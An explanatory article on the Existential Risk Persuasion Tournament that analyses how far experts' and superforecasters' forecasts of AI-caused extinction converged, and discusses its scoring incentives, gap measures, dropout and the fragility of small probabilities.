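# Belief movement during the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

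## How the tournament worked and why its organizers expected agreement

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated how likely humanity is to go extinct, or to suffer a catastrophe short of extinction, because of artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and other causes. They explained their estimates to each other in writing and revised those estimates during the tournament. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run and mostly geopolitical questions. The other 80 were experts on one of the risks or on long-run risk in general. Participants disagreed about the likelihood of extinction from AI by 2100 more than about most other questions. FRI expected argument to narrow this disagreement, but for the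 most part it did not. The experts' final median estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock's earlier tournaments, run with US government funding, had identified the superforecasters, the contestants who made unusually accurate forecasts over a year or two about things like foreign elections, the price of gold or the chance of protests in a country.

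In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that he and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. Many people were then citing a table of risks to humanity from *The Precipice*, a recent book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, although the estimates were Ord's alone. The COVID-19 pandemic had made at least one of the risks vivid. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what many people thought about all of these risks together, but found only a hurried conference poll and some scattered reports.

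They also found that writers used "AI risk" to mean anything from a nuisance to human extinction. FRI spent about six months writing definitions, and the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe ran to three pages. Shared definitions matter in a study of belief change because people who mean different things by "catastrophe" can give different forecasts without disagreeing about the world, and their forecasts can later converge without anyone having learned anything.

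### The participants

In the spring of 2022 Tetlock's team published a call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. They wanted people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and who could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomized trial. FRI also wrote to university departments, research laboratories and organizations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter.

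About 500 people applied. Two analysts, working independently, sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled the cases on which they differed. The 80 experts they chose were 32 specialists in AI, 15 in general long-run risk, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. AI has the largest share because FRI had more questions about AI than about anything else. (Rose Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, gives the totals of experts and superforecasters the other way round. Her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which a total of 80 would not allow.)

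In this literature, a "domain expert" is an expert answering a question in their own field. A climate scientist is a domain expert on climate and a non-domain expert on AI. FRI's median forecast of extinction from AI among AI experts comes from about 30 people, so it can shift noticeably if a few forecasters near the middle change their minds.

The experts and the superforecasters also differed in their prior involvement with existential risk. In the previous year, 44% of the experts reported having spent over 200 hours working directly on causes related to it, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. And 42% of the experts reported having attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them consider extinction from AI a leading concern. Many of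 the experts had therefore heard the case for AI risk long before June 2022, among people who took it seriously. More of the arguments seemed likely to be new to the superforecasters, which would be a reason to expect their beliefs to move more.

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample because they were the ones willing to spend four months on the project. He thinks some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks than on estimating them. Three superforecasters told him that they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. Both kinds of absence would make the gap between experts and superforecasters smaller in the tournament than in the wider groups. The large share of effective altruists among the experts probably widened the gap, since AI researchers at large need not share that movement's priorities.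 We can still compare the same person's forecasts in June and in October, but these selection effects limit what we can say about experts in general, including how they would respond to argument.

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public on the same risks. They took no part in the teams or the debate.

### The questions

Every participant had to answer the questions about the main long-run risks. FRI also gave each person a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as one on the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024. Participants could choose to answer more of these.

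Two of the long-run questions concern AI. The AI extinction question is how likely AI is to cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The AI catastrophe question is how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people in 2022) within a five-year period by the same dates.

In practice, extinction would also count as a catastrophe, because humanity could not shrink from eight billion people to 5,000 before 2100 without losing far more than a tenth of its population in some five-year span. A consistent forecaster must therefore consider catastrophe at least as likely as extinction. Someone who thinks AI could kill a billion people but would never reach the last remote settlements can give catastrophe a high probability and extinction a very low one.

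### The four stages

The XPT had four stages. At each stage, participants could revise their forecasts, and FRI asked for a written rationale for each one. The rationales and discussions total more than five million words.

In the first stage, each participant made forecasts privately, before seeing any other participant's. These forecasts reflect what they had read and thought beforehand, so they are the baseline for any claim about persuasion.

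In stage two, FRI put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters and experts in teams with other experts. It mixed fields within the expert teams, so that an AI specialist would discuss AI with people who studied nuclear weapons or pathogens. An AI expert could well meet doubters at this stage, but those doubters would also be experts. An expert's forecast that moved in stage two therefore cannot have moved because a superforecaster on the platform argued for the change.

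Stage three combined the teams, so superforecasters and experts read and answered one another. This was the first stage where persuasion between the two groups could show up in the forecasts. They wrote to each other on an online platform. FRI did not require video calls or appoint anyone to guide pairs of opponents to the source of their disagreement.

In stage four, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. A team whose forecast is far from the rest may move because it has met a new argument or only because it dislikes standing alone, and the revised forecast alone does not show which.

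This order helps roughly separate the causes of a change in belief. Movement between stages one and two reflects second thoughts and discussion with one's own side, while later movement also includes the effect of the other side. The separation is only rough because everyone went through the stages in the same order, so by stage three participants had also had more time to think and more news about AI to read than in June.

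### What participants could earn

Forecasting tournaments normally pay for accuracy, and the XPT did so for its shorter-run questions. FRI set aside money from its grant for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected result when they report exactly what they believe. The standard example is a penalty equal to the square of the error. If a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance and reports 20%, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Reporting any other number raises the expected penalty, to 0.20 if she reports 0% and to 0.25 if she reports 50%.

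No such payment can work for 2100, because most participants will not be alive to collect it, and on the AI extinction question nobody could collect for correctly predicting extinction. Shortly before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) argued that when feedback on accuracy is this slow, organizers have to add measures of how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. The main such measure is reciprocal scoring.

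*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The organizer divides forecasters with good records into two teams that do not communicate, and each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance between the prediction and the median grows. For a long-run risk, XPT participants gave their own belief and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would each say.

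To illustrate the scoring, suppose the superforecasters' median for some risk is 1% and the experts' median is 5%. One participant predicts medians of 1.5% and 4%. Her errors are 0.5 and 1 percentage points, and their squares add up to 1.25. Another participant believes the risk is 4%, assumes that all sensible people agree with him, and predicts 4% for both groups. His errors are 3 and 1 percentage points, and their squares add up to 10, so he earns less. The first participant would get the same score whether she herself believed the risk was 0.01% or 30%.

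Karger and colleagues use a small game to explain why rewarding agreement could lead people to the truth. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same figure. They could all answer zero without thinking, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Now suppose that Anna always does the serious work, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the game does, and that all three expect serious work to lead to the same figure. Then 500 million is the only equilibrium left, because Bob and Charlie have to match someone who does the serious work, which gives them a reason to do it too.

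The same paper lists weaknesses in the method. Forecasters may be lazy. They may leave out something they know because they doubt that the other team knows it. If they think the other team is biased, they will do best by predicting the biased answer. To address this last problem, the paper proposes using forecasters whose track records give others little reason to suspect bias.

That remedy fits the XPT badly. An expert who thought superforecasters were complacent about AI would earn the most by predicting that they would give a low number, even if he believed a high one himself. The argument from Anna's game assumes that people expect careful thought to lead everyone to the same answer, but many participants had reason to expect two different answers on AI risk. Reciprocal scoring in the XPT is therefore better evidence of how well each side understood the other than of how large the risk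 is.

The method has experimental support on easier, short-run questions. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris a trial in which 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500, forecast questions with known resolution dates. One group had no incentive for accuracy, one had a proper scoring rule, and one had to predict what superforecasters would say. The last two groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. The trial could not test whether the result carries over to questions about 2100.

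Hadshar writes that FRI used reciprocal scoring to incentivize the forecasts for years after 2030. This is only loosely true, because the money depended on the two predictions about other people. Karger calls the participants' own beliefs, the numbers FRI mainly reports, unincentivized. On the AI extinction question, then, participants could not lose money by sticking to their own beliefs or earn more by pretending to have been convinced, which makes any change in these numbers easier to accept as sincere.

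The third incentive was a set of cash prizes, which FRI paid to the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. In the call for volunteers, Tetlock's team had said they wanted explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction". One can eventually check the direction for a question that resolves in 2024, but questions about 2100 have to rely on teammates' votes. Votes are an imperfect substitute because a reader can find a comment useful and vote for it without changing his forecast.

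### The expectation of agreement

Avital Morris, in a post written with FRI after the tournament, says the organizers had expected deliberation and argument to lead forecasters to update on one another's beliefs and "eventually converge on similar probabilities". Karger similarly recalls hoping that people might come to agree if they thought about these topics together. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, an outside account, describes a plan to combine the experts' knowledge of their fields with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce good joint forecasts.

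These recollections of what people expected may be unreliable, but the expectation was reasonable and fits the tournament's design. Each group seemed to know something the other didn't. A superforecaster who knows little about machine learning should treat a specialist's alarm as some evidence of danger, and a specialist with no forecasting record should treat the calm of proven forecasters as some evidence against it. If each gives the other's view any weight, their estimates should move closer together. There was also a recent precedent in a second study, in which Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters to predict one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and the forecasts converged. However, everyone in that study was a superforecaster, and the questions concerned the next year or two.

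Two measures are needed to judge whether the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts converged. The percentage-point gap is the experts' median minus the superforecasters' median, and the ratio gap is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'. One gap can narrow when the other doesn't, as some invented figures show.

| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Percentage-point gap | Ratio gap |
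|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8% | 1% | 7 | 8 |
| Each side moves towards the other | 4% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Both sides halve their forecasts | 4% | 0.5% | 3.5 | 8 |

In the second row, the groups have converged by either measure. In the third, the percentage-point gap has halved, but the superforecasters have moved away from where the experts began, and the experts still put the risk eight times higher than the superforecasters do. Read plainly, the organizers' expectation was something like the second row, with experts lowering their estimates, superforecasters raising theirs, and both gaps shrinking.

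The superforecasters' arguments could have influenced the experts only from stage three onwards, so any fall in the experts' median between stages one and two would have come from other experts' influence or from second thoughts. To be evidence of persuasion between the groups, a later change would also have to appear among the same people at both dates, because a median can shift when some participants drop out.

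## How far the gap on AI risk closed between the first and last forecasts

In the first stage of the XPT, before participants had seen one another's forecasts, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end of October 2022, the two medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

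| | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Percentage-point gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 12 |
| End of the tournament | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | 7.9 |

Karger gave the first-stage figures to Luisa Rodriguez in the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. The final figures match those Hadshar reports, which come from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters.

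*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, FRI's post on the results, gives the median expert's final forecast for human extinction by 2100 from any cause as 6%, and the median superforecaster's as 1%. This 6% is separate from the experts' starting 6% for AI. Later in his interview, Karger recalled the AI forecasts as 6% and 1%, which appear to be the all-cause figures. A reader who took them for the final AI forecasts would conclude that the AI experts had ended where they began.

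### The two measures of the gap

The gap fell by 2.88 percentage points, or 52%. Karger rounds this to a drop from 5.5 points to 2.5 and says the gap roughly halved.

The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from 12 to 7.9, which closed about 17% of the gap on a logarithmic scale (the natural logarithm fell from 2.48 to 2.07). This scale puts perfect agreement, a ratio of 1, at zero and counts every doubling as an equal step. The raw drop of a third overstates the change because it treats a ratio of 0 as perfect agreement. If each further tournament closed the same share of the remaining gap, it would take seven tournaments, including this one, to bring the experts' median within twice the superforecasters'. Karger, speaking loosely, describes the ratio as going from about ten to about ten, and says that anyone who cares only about ratios should see little convergence.

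All of the narrowing came from the experts, whose median halved to 3%. The superforecasters' median fell by about a quarter, from 0.5% to 0.38%, which took it further from the experts' median. Had it stayed at 0.5%, the final gap would have been 2.5 percentage points instead of 2.62, and the experts' median would have been 6 times the superforecasters' instead of about 8 times. The superforecasters' fall therefore made little difference in percentage points, but on a logarithmic scale it cancelled about two-fifths of the narrowing that the experts' halving would have produced.

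The right measure depends on what the forecasts are for. Karger argues for ratios because people often multiply a probability by the harm the event would do. If extinction would kill eight billion people, a 3% chance of it means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. Someone who believes the second estimate should therefore pay about an eighth as much to avert the danger as someone who believes the first. Forecasts of 50% and 60% are much further apart in percentage points, but the expected harm is only a fifth greater at 60%.

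Percentage points are more useful for someone with a target for absolute risk. Suppose a government wants the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 to be below 5%. The AI experts' final median forecast was 12%, so by their estimate the government would have to more than halve the risk. The superforecasters' median was about 2%, which already meets the target.

Karger also suggests running an analysis with each group's number to see whether the conclusion changes. His example is Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used XPT forecasts to help judge whether faster science is worth the dangers it may bring. Many of Clancy's results depended on whose forecasts he used. Four months of debate did little to help a user in his position, who would have had to choose between 6% and 0.5% at the start and between 3% and 0.38% at the end.

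The ratio between the two sides' forecasts is a better guide than the percentage-point gap to whether argument brought them together. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, a person who learns something new should multiply the odds of an event by a factor that reflects how strongly the evidence favours it. Two people who read the same evidence the same way use the same factor. If the evidence halves the odds, someone at 6% goes to about 3% and someone at 0.5% goes to about 0.25%. Their ratio has barely changed, but the percentage-point gap has halved even though neither has conceded anything to the other.

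The superforecasters' median odds fell to about 76% of their starting value. If the AI experts had reacted to events in the same way, their median would have dropped from 6% to 4.6%, and the gap would have shrunk from 5.5 to 4.2 percentage points. More than two-fifths of the closing in percentage points could therefore have happened without any change in how far the groups disagreed about the evidence. The rest of the experts' fall, from 4.6% to 3%, might count as convergence. This calculation is rough, because a group's median may not move as one person's forecast would, and the groups may have read the same events differently.

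### Whether the experts' fall was more than chance

Karger says the p-value for the narrowing is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, if one treats the forecasts as independent. A p-value here is the probability that chance would produce a change at least this large if the forecasters had no real tendency to converge. Karger rightly puts little weight on this p-value.

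The forecasts were not independent, because the experts worked in teams, read their teammates' rationales and followed the same news. If one persuasive team member convinces four others to lower their forecasts, a test that assumes independence counts five pieces of evidence when there is really closer to one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each team had five AI experts and that the correlation between any two teammates' changes was 0.3. The usual correction divides the sample by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, which is 2.2. The 29 experts would then provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, and a p-value of 0.04 would rise to about 0.17. The true correlation could be lower or higher, but a result that is barely significant under independence can easily become non-significant under a realistic assumption.

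The sample is also small. The median of 29 forecasts is the 15th in order of size. If the 15th is 6% and the 12th is 3%, three experts at 6% or above could halve the median by cutting their forecasts to 2%, even if the other 26 changed nothing, because the old 12th forecast would become the new 15th. On the related question of total extinction risk by 2100, a commenter on FRI's announcement reported that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the domain experts' median was about three times the lower end. A halving is not large compared with that range, although the interval describes uncertainty about a median at one date, and comparing the same people at two dates can be more precise.

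Karger mentions that the groups also converged on AI extinction by 2050 and, to some extent, on extinction from all causes, though he gives no figures for either. These results add less evidence of convergence than they seem to, because one change of mind can move all three forecasts. An expert who lowers her forecast for AI extinction by 2100 will usually lower her forecast for 2050 as well, and her forecast for total extinction risk will probably fall too, since AI made up a large part of that total in these forecasts.

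### Persuasion or news

Even if the fall were clearly significant, its cause would still be uncertain. Karger suggests that the superforecasters may have persuaded some of the experts, or that the experts may have become less worried because of the news, as more people turned their attention to AI safety during those months. All the participants took part in the debate, so there is no comparison group of experts who forecast again in October without debating, which would show the effect of the news alone.

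The superforecasters' median gives some support to the news explanation. If the experts had been persuading the superforecasters, that median should have risen. Instead, both medians fell, as they would if the news had been reassuring. But the experts' median fell by a much larger proportion, so news can explain the whole pattern only if it reassured the experts more. It may have, since people who follow a field closely notice developments that others miss. The superforecasters' arguments may also have had some effect.

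Knowing when the fall happened would help to decide between these explanations, since the superforecasters could not have caused a fall in the second stage. Karger gives medians only for the first stage and the end of the tournament, so the fall could have happened at any point in between. News could influence the forecasts only until 31 October 2022, when participants made their last revisions. That was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so none of these changes reflect the public alarm about AI that followed.

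### How the organizers describe the result

The organizers' summaries sound more negative than a halving of the gap would suggest. The working paper, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament, and FRI wrote in its announcement of the paper that few participants changed their minds. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), stated that "neither side materially moved the other's views". Karger also described persuasion as "largely a wash" in the interview where he mentions the halving.

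These statements are mostly compatible because they are about different things. The summaries cover the whole tournament, while the halving concerns one question that Karger picked out because it had moved. He says there was very little convergence on some of the other long-run risks. The announcement's remark is about how many people changed their minds, and a median can halve when only a few do. The journal paper's statement is about influence, and it could be true even if every expert had lowered their forecast, provided they did so because of the news or other experts.

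The journal paper's conclusion looks right for the superforecasters, because their median for AI extinction moved away from what the experts were arguing for. It is less certain for the experts. Their median fell from 6% to 3%, which would matter to most people who use such forecasts, and the medians neither show nor rule out that the superforecasters persuaded the experts. For this question, it would be safer to say that there was little convergence and possibly some persuasion of the experts.

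The evidence on the shorter-run questions is weaker. Karger says in one place that forecasts on these converged very little, and in another that FRI did not have enough data to measure convergence. The 45 questions were spread over the participants, so too few people gave both an early forecast and a later one, which he considers a flaw in the project. FRI therefore reports only final forecasts for these questions, and we cannot learn much from them about whether people who failed to agree about 2100 did agree about 2024.

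### The gap that remained

The table below has the final medians for both AI questions, as Hadshar reports them, with the two gaps worked out for each date.

| Question | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | Percentage-point gap | | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |
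| | Ratio gap | | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Percentage-point gap | | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |
| | Ratio gap | | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

The dates rank in opposite orders on the two measures of disagreement, so a claim that the groups disagreed more about the near or the distant future is incomplete without the measure. In percentage points, they were furthest apart on 2100 and almost agreed on 2030. By ratio, they disagreed most about 2030. The experts put the chance of extinction by then at one in 5,000, and the superforecasters put it at one in a million.

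Part of the disagreement was about timing. Of the extinction risk that the superforecasters saw before 2100, roughly 92% came after 2050. For the AI experts the share was about 63%. (These shares are approximate because the difference between two medians is not the median of the differences.)

The two groups were closer on how often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth of theirs. The experts' median for catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters', which accounts for most of the 7.9-fold gap on extinction. So the main disagreement was over whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all. Karger gives no first-stage medians for catastrophe, so it is unclear whether the experts' 12% had also fallen from a higher forecast.

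FRI mainly reports medians, and the 2030 question illustrates why. In the comments under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, an FRI analyst noted that one superforecaster's first-stage forecast of AI extinction by 2030 was 21.9%. In a group of 88, that forecast alone would put the average at about 0.25%, some 2,500 times the final median. The lowest forecast was 0% at every stage. One commenter wondered whether this was due to rounding, since a forecaster who really means 0% is claiming to be certain. Neither extreme distorts the median, but the median can also stay the same while people far from the middle change their forecasts a great deal.

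### Other risks

Measured in percentage points, FRI found the two groups furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the relative disagreement was similar for both risks. Karger gives final medians for nuclear extinction by 2100 of 0.5% among nuclear experts and 0.07% among superforecasters. That gap is less than half a percentage point, but the experts' forecast is about seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as for AI. Switching from one group's forecast to the other's would therefore change an estimate of expected damage by a similar factor for either risk.

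The experts' final median for extinction from all causes was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, a gap of five percentage points and a ratio of six. For a catastrophe of any kind by 2100, the medians were 20% and 9%. That gap of 11 points is the largest of all, but the ratio, a little over two, is one of the smallest.

Forecasts on the main biological catastrophe questions cannot be compared across stages because FRI asked those questions only once, in a survey after the main tournament. FRI had left them out of the tournament because its funders worried that discussing how pathogens might cause a catastrophe could spread dangerous information. In the survey, the superforecasters' median forecasts were 0.8% for engineered pathogens killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 1% for natural pathogens doing so.

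### How fragile small probabilities are

All of this assumes that a forecast of 3% or 0.38% expresses a definite belief, and FRI's survey of the public gives some reason to doubt that. FRI recruited the respondents through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. Their median forecasts were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts. Karger's first reaction was to wonder whether FRI had learned anything by consulting the specialists.

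FRI then asked the same people again, this time showing them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their actual probabilities, but no arguments about AI. The median forecast for extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. The median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million.

The reference probabilities may have helped people say what they had meant all along. Most people have little practice telling 2% from one in 300,000, and may say "2%" to mean "very unlikely". Karger mentions a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

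Karger also tried the method on Rodriguez during the interview, by asking for the chance that someone in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he gave her the figure for lightning as a reference probability, about one in 300,000, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to his answer of around one in 50,000. Karger stresses that one example does not show that the method works on average.

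The other reading is that the examples gave people new numbers to copy. When FRI repeated the exercise without the lowest reference probabilities, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been badly calibrated, or may have meant that the event was as unlikely as anything on the list. Either way, one in 30 million is hardly a more trustworthy measure of their belief than 2% was. The second survey also asked for "one in so many" odds instead of percentages. Commenters on FRI's announcement disagreed over whether the new format or the examples had the larger effect, and their effects can't be separated because the survey changed both at once.

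As of September 2024, FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but another commenter replied that even a far smaller effect could be enormous. In his example, a new format lowers the superforecasters' forecasts a thousandfold, from 0.38% to 0.00038%, and the experts' ten-thousandfold, from 3% to 0.0003%, which would make the experts the less worried group.

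The percentage format has more limited implications for changes between stages. FRI did not switch its participants from percentages to odds halfway through, so a switch cannot explain why the experts' median fell. If the percentage format inflated everyone's forecasts by the same factor throughout, correcting for it would leave the ratio gap and its small decline unchanged, but would shrink the percentage-point gap along with the forecasts. If the format inflated the two groups' forecasts by different factors, neither gap reliably measures how far they disagreed, although the direction in which each group moved would be unaffected.

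The effect could also have operated during the tournament, because participants saw one another's forecasts. An expert who had forecast 6% and then read a teammate's careful case for 0.01% might have treated that number as something like a reference probability. He might then have lowered his forecast because he used the scale differently, even though his view of AI hadn't changed. That would look like persuasion in the data. The experts' forecasts could equally have pulled the superforecasters' up, but the superforecasters' median fell, so the effect cannot have been strong in both directions. Still, when a few examples can produce a 600,000-fold change, it is hard to treat a twofold change over four months as proof that anyone came to see the danger differently.

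## Which participants changed their forecasts

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few participants of any kind changed their minds, even among the most active, and even though participants could earn money by persuading others. We can't infer how many of the AI experts changed their minds from the group's fall from 6% to 3%.

FRI found little movement even among the active participants, which counts against one explanation for the lack of movement, that most people barely read what others wrote. Some clearly did not engage much, and one participant remembered only about a third of his group joining the discussion. The medians alone could not rule out this explanation, because they could have hidden a shift towards the other side if only the active third had moved.

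However, participants chose how active to be. Another participant recalled that FRI no longer required anyone to post by the time superforecasters and experts were on the same teams. People who kept posting may have known more than their teammates, but they may also have been more attached to their views. The most active participants probably saw the most opposing arguments, but they may also have been the hardest to persuade.

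FRI did not quantify "few" in its announcement, and any number would depend on what counts as a change. For example, counting only participants who moved by at least one percentage point would leave out a superforecaster who halved her forecast from 0.5%. Most superforecasters started below 1%, so they could not have lowered their forecasts by a full point.

### Movement by type and by starting forecast

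Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris first and last medians on AI extinction only for the AI experts and the superforecasters. The same figures for the nuclear, biological and climate experts would help explain why the AI experts lowered their forecasts. A nuclear specialist, for example, may have known no more about AI than a superforecaster did, but spent the second stage on a team of experts. If these other experts lowered their forecasts of AI extinction as much as the AI experts did, the cause was probably something that happened in the expert teams. If they didn't, the cause more likely had to do with what AI specialists knew or followed. Karger noticed that experts in the same field had strongly correlated beliefs, which is a reason not to treat all 80 experts as one group.

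FRI's working paper plots the forecasts on each question, separating domain experts from non-domain experts. The axes stop a little above the 95th percentile of all participants, so the plots omit the highest forecasts, including that of the superforecaster who began with a 21.9% chance of AI extinction by 2030. The plots therefore don't show how far the most worried participants moved, although they had the most room to lower their forecasts.

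FRI has also released the raw data. If the files identify each forecaster by a code, anyone could calculate how much the odds changed for each person who answered the AI extinction question at both the first and last stages, then sort the results by type of forecaster. Measuring how active each person was would also require a record of how often they posted.

Some of the groups would be very small. Only 15 participants were experts in general long-run risk. For their median forecast of extinction from all causes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was about five times the lower end, a wider range than for the domain experts or the superforecasters. Even if their median halved, the change could easily be due to chance.

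Sorting people by their starting forecast creates a different problem. Suppose two experts both believe the risk is about 5%, but neither is sure how to put it into a number. In June one writes 10% and the other 2.5%, and in October both write 5%. In a table arranged by starting forecast, they would seem to have persuaded each other, since one halved his forecast and the other doubled hers, though neither changed their mind. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any group chosen for its extreme first answers. An analyst could reduce the problem by sorting people by their first-stage forecasts and then measuring only the change between the second stage and the fourth. That would also leave out any change before the experts and superforecasters met.

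### Participants who left

Reportedly, 51% of the 80 experts (about 41) and 19% of the 89 superforecasters (about 17) dropped out before the end. An analyst can either keep counting their forecasts or exclude them, and either choice can mislead.

Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%. The table shows what happens to the median when two of them leave.

| | Final forecasts of those who stayed | Median without the leavers | Median with the leavers' last forecasts |
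|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves or changes | 1%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 20% | 6% | 6% |
| The experts at 10% and 20% leave, and nobody changes | 1%, 3%, 6% | 3% | 6% |
| The experts at 6% and 10% leave, and the other three halve their forecasts | 0.5%, 1.5%, 10% | 1.5% | 6% |

In the second row, leaving out the two leavers halves the median although nobody has changed their mind. In the third row, everyone who stayed has halved their forecast. Keeping the leavers' forecasts hides this change, and leaving them out exaggerates it, because the median then falls to a quarter of its starting value. Comparing the same people at both dates avoids both errors. In the third row, the median for the three who stayed fell from 3% to 1.5%.

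FRI seems to have kept the forecasts of people who dropped out when it calculated the final medians. If 17 of the 89 superforecasters left, 72 remained, but the final median for AI extinction comes from 88, so it must include at least 16 who had left. The figures for the AI experts also fit this, since the final median includes 29 of the 32. If FRI had excluded everyone who dropped out, at most three AI experts could have left. At least 38 of the other 48 experts would then have had to leave to reach the total of 41 experts who dropped out, which is possible but unlikely.

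The AI experts' median forecast for AI extinction fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end. The most worried experts dropping out probably does not explain the fall, because everyone had to answer this question, so the two medians should cover roughly the same people. At least a few AI experts must have lowered their forecasts.

Keeping the leavers' forecasts may also make the medians understate how much the remaining experts moved. About 71 of the 88 superforecasters could still revise their forecasts at the end, but only about 14 of the 29 AI experts could if they dropped out at the same rate as the other experts. The method would therefore tend to hide more movement among the experts than among the superforecasters. We can't be sure that it did, because dropout rates don't show when people left. Some experts may have cut their forecasts in September and dropped out in October,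 so the leavers would account for part of the fall.

An expert who left during the second stage never debated a superforecaster on the platform, so their unchanged forecast is not evidence that such debate fails to persuade people. If half the experts left early, counting how many participants changed their forecasts across the whole tournament would make the debate look less persuasive than it was. FRI's finding about the most active participants is better evidence, because people who left early had less time to become active.

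### Who agreed to take part

One commenter on FRI's announcement argued that the high dropout rate among experts points to a problem with who joined. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an AI researcher, and the dropout rate suggests that many experts had second thoughts. The commenter guessed that the experts who signed up were unusually high in openness, the personality trait of being drawn to new and unorthodox ideas. Openness might also make someone more willing to accept that humanity could go extinct this century. If so, personality differences explain part of the gap that FRI found between experts and superforecasters.

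This is a plausible explanation for why the experts' forecasts were so high. It does less to explain why so few people moved, since open-minded experts should have been easier to persuade than most. The experts' median fell by a larger proportion than the superforecasters', which is consistent with this explanation but also with many others. Because FRI kept the forecasts of people who left, the final medians reflect the kind of expert who joined, whether or not they stayed. Dropout mainly affected the debate, because superforecasters in stage three could argue only with the experts who were still there.

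When FRI asked about causes of extinction outside human control, such as asteroids and solar flares, the experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.004%, and the superforecasters' forecast was almost identical. Karger's results give one reason to doubt a simple version of the objection, because experts who were just more willing to believe in disasters should have given higher forecasts for every cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, since scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Astral Codex Ten observed that the two groups agreed wherever there was clear past data, including on global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. Personality may have little effect on forecasts based on a historical record and much more on forecasts about AI.

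The commenter proposed that FRI recruit academics and doctoral students at American universities who work on unrelated subjects, and for whom joining a long forecasting tournament would be as unusual and demanding a choice as it was for the experts. If the recruits' forecasts of AI risk were close to the experts', the kind of person who signs up would explain much of the gap between experts and superforecasters, but not if they were close to the superforecasters'. FRI's survey of the public can't be used to test this, because filling in a survey isn't unusual.

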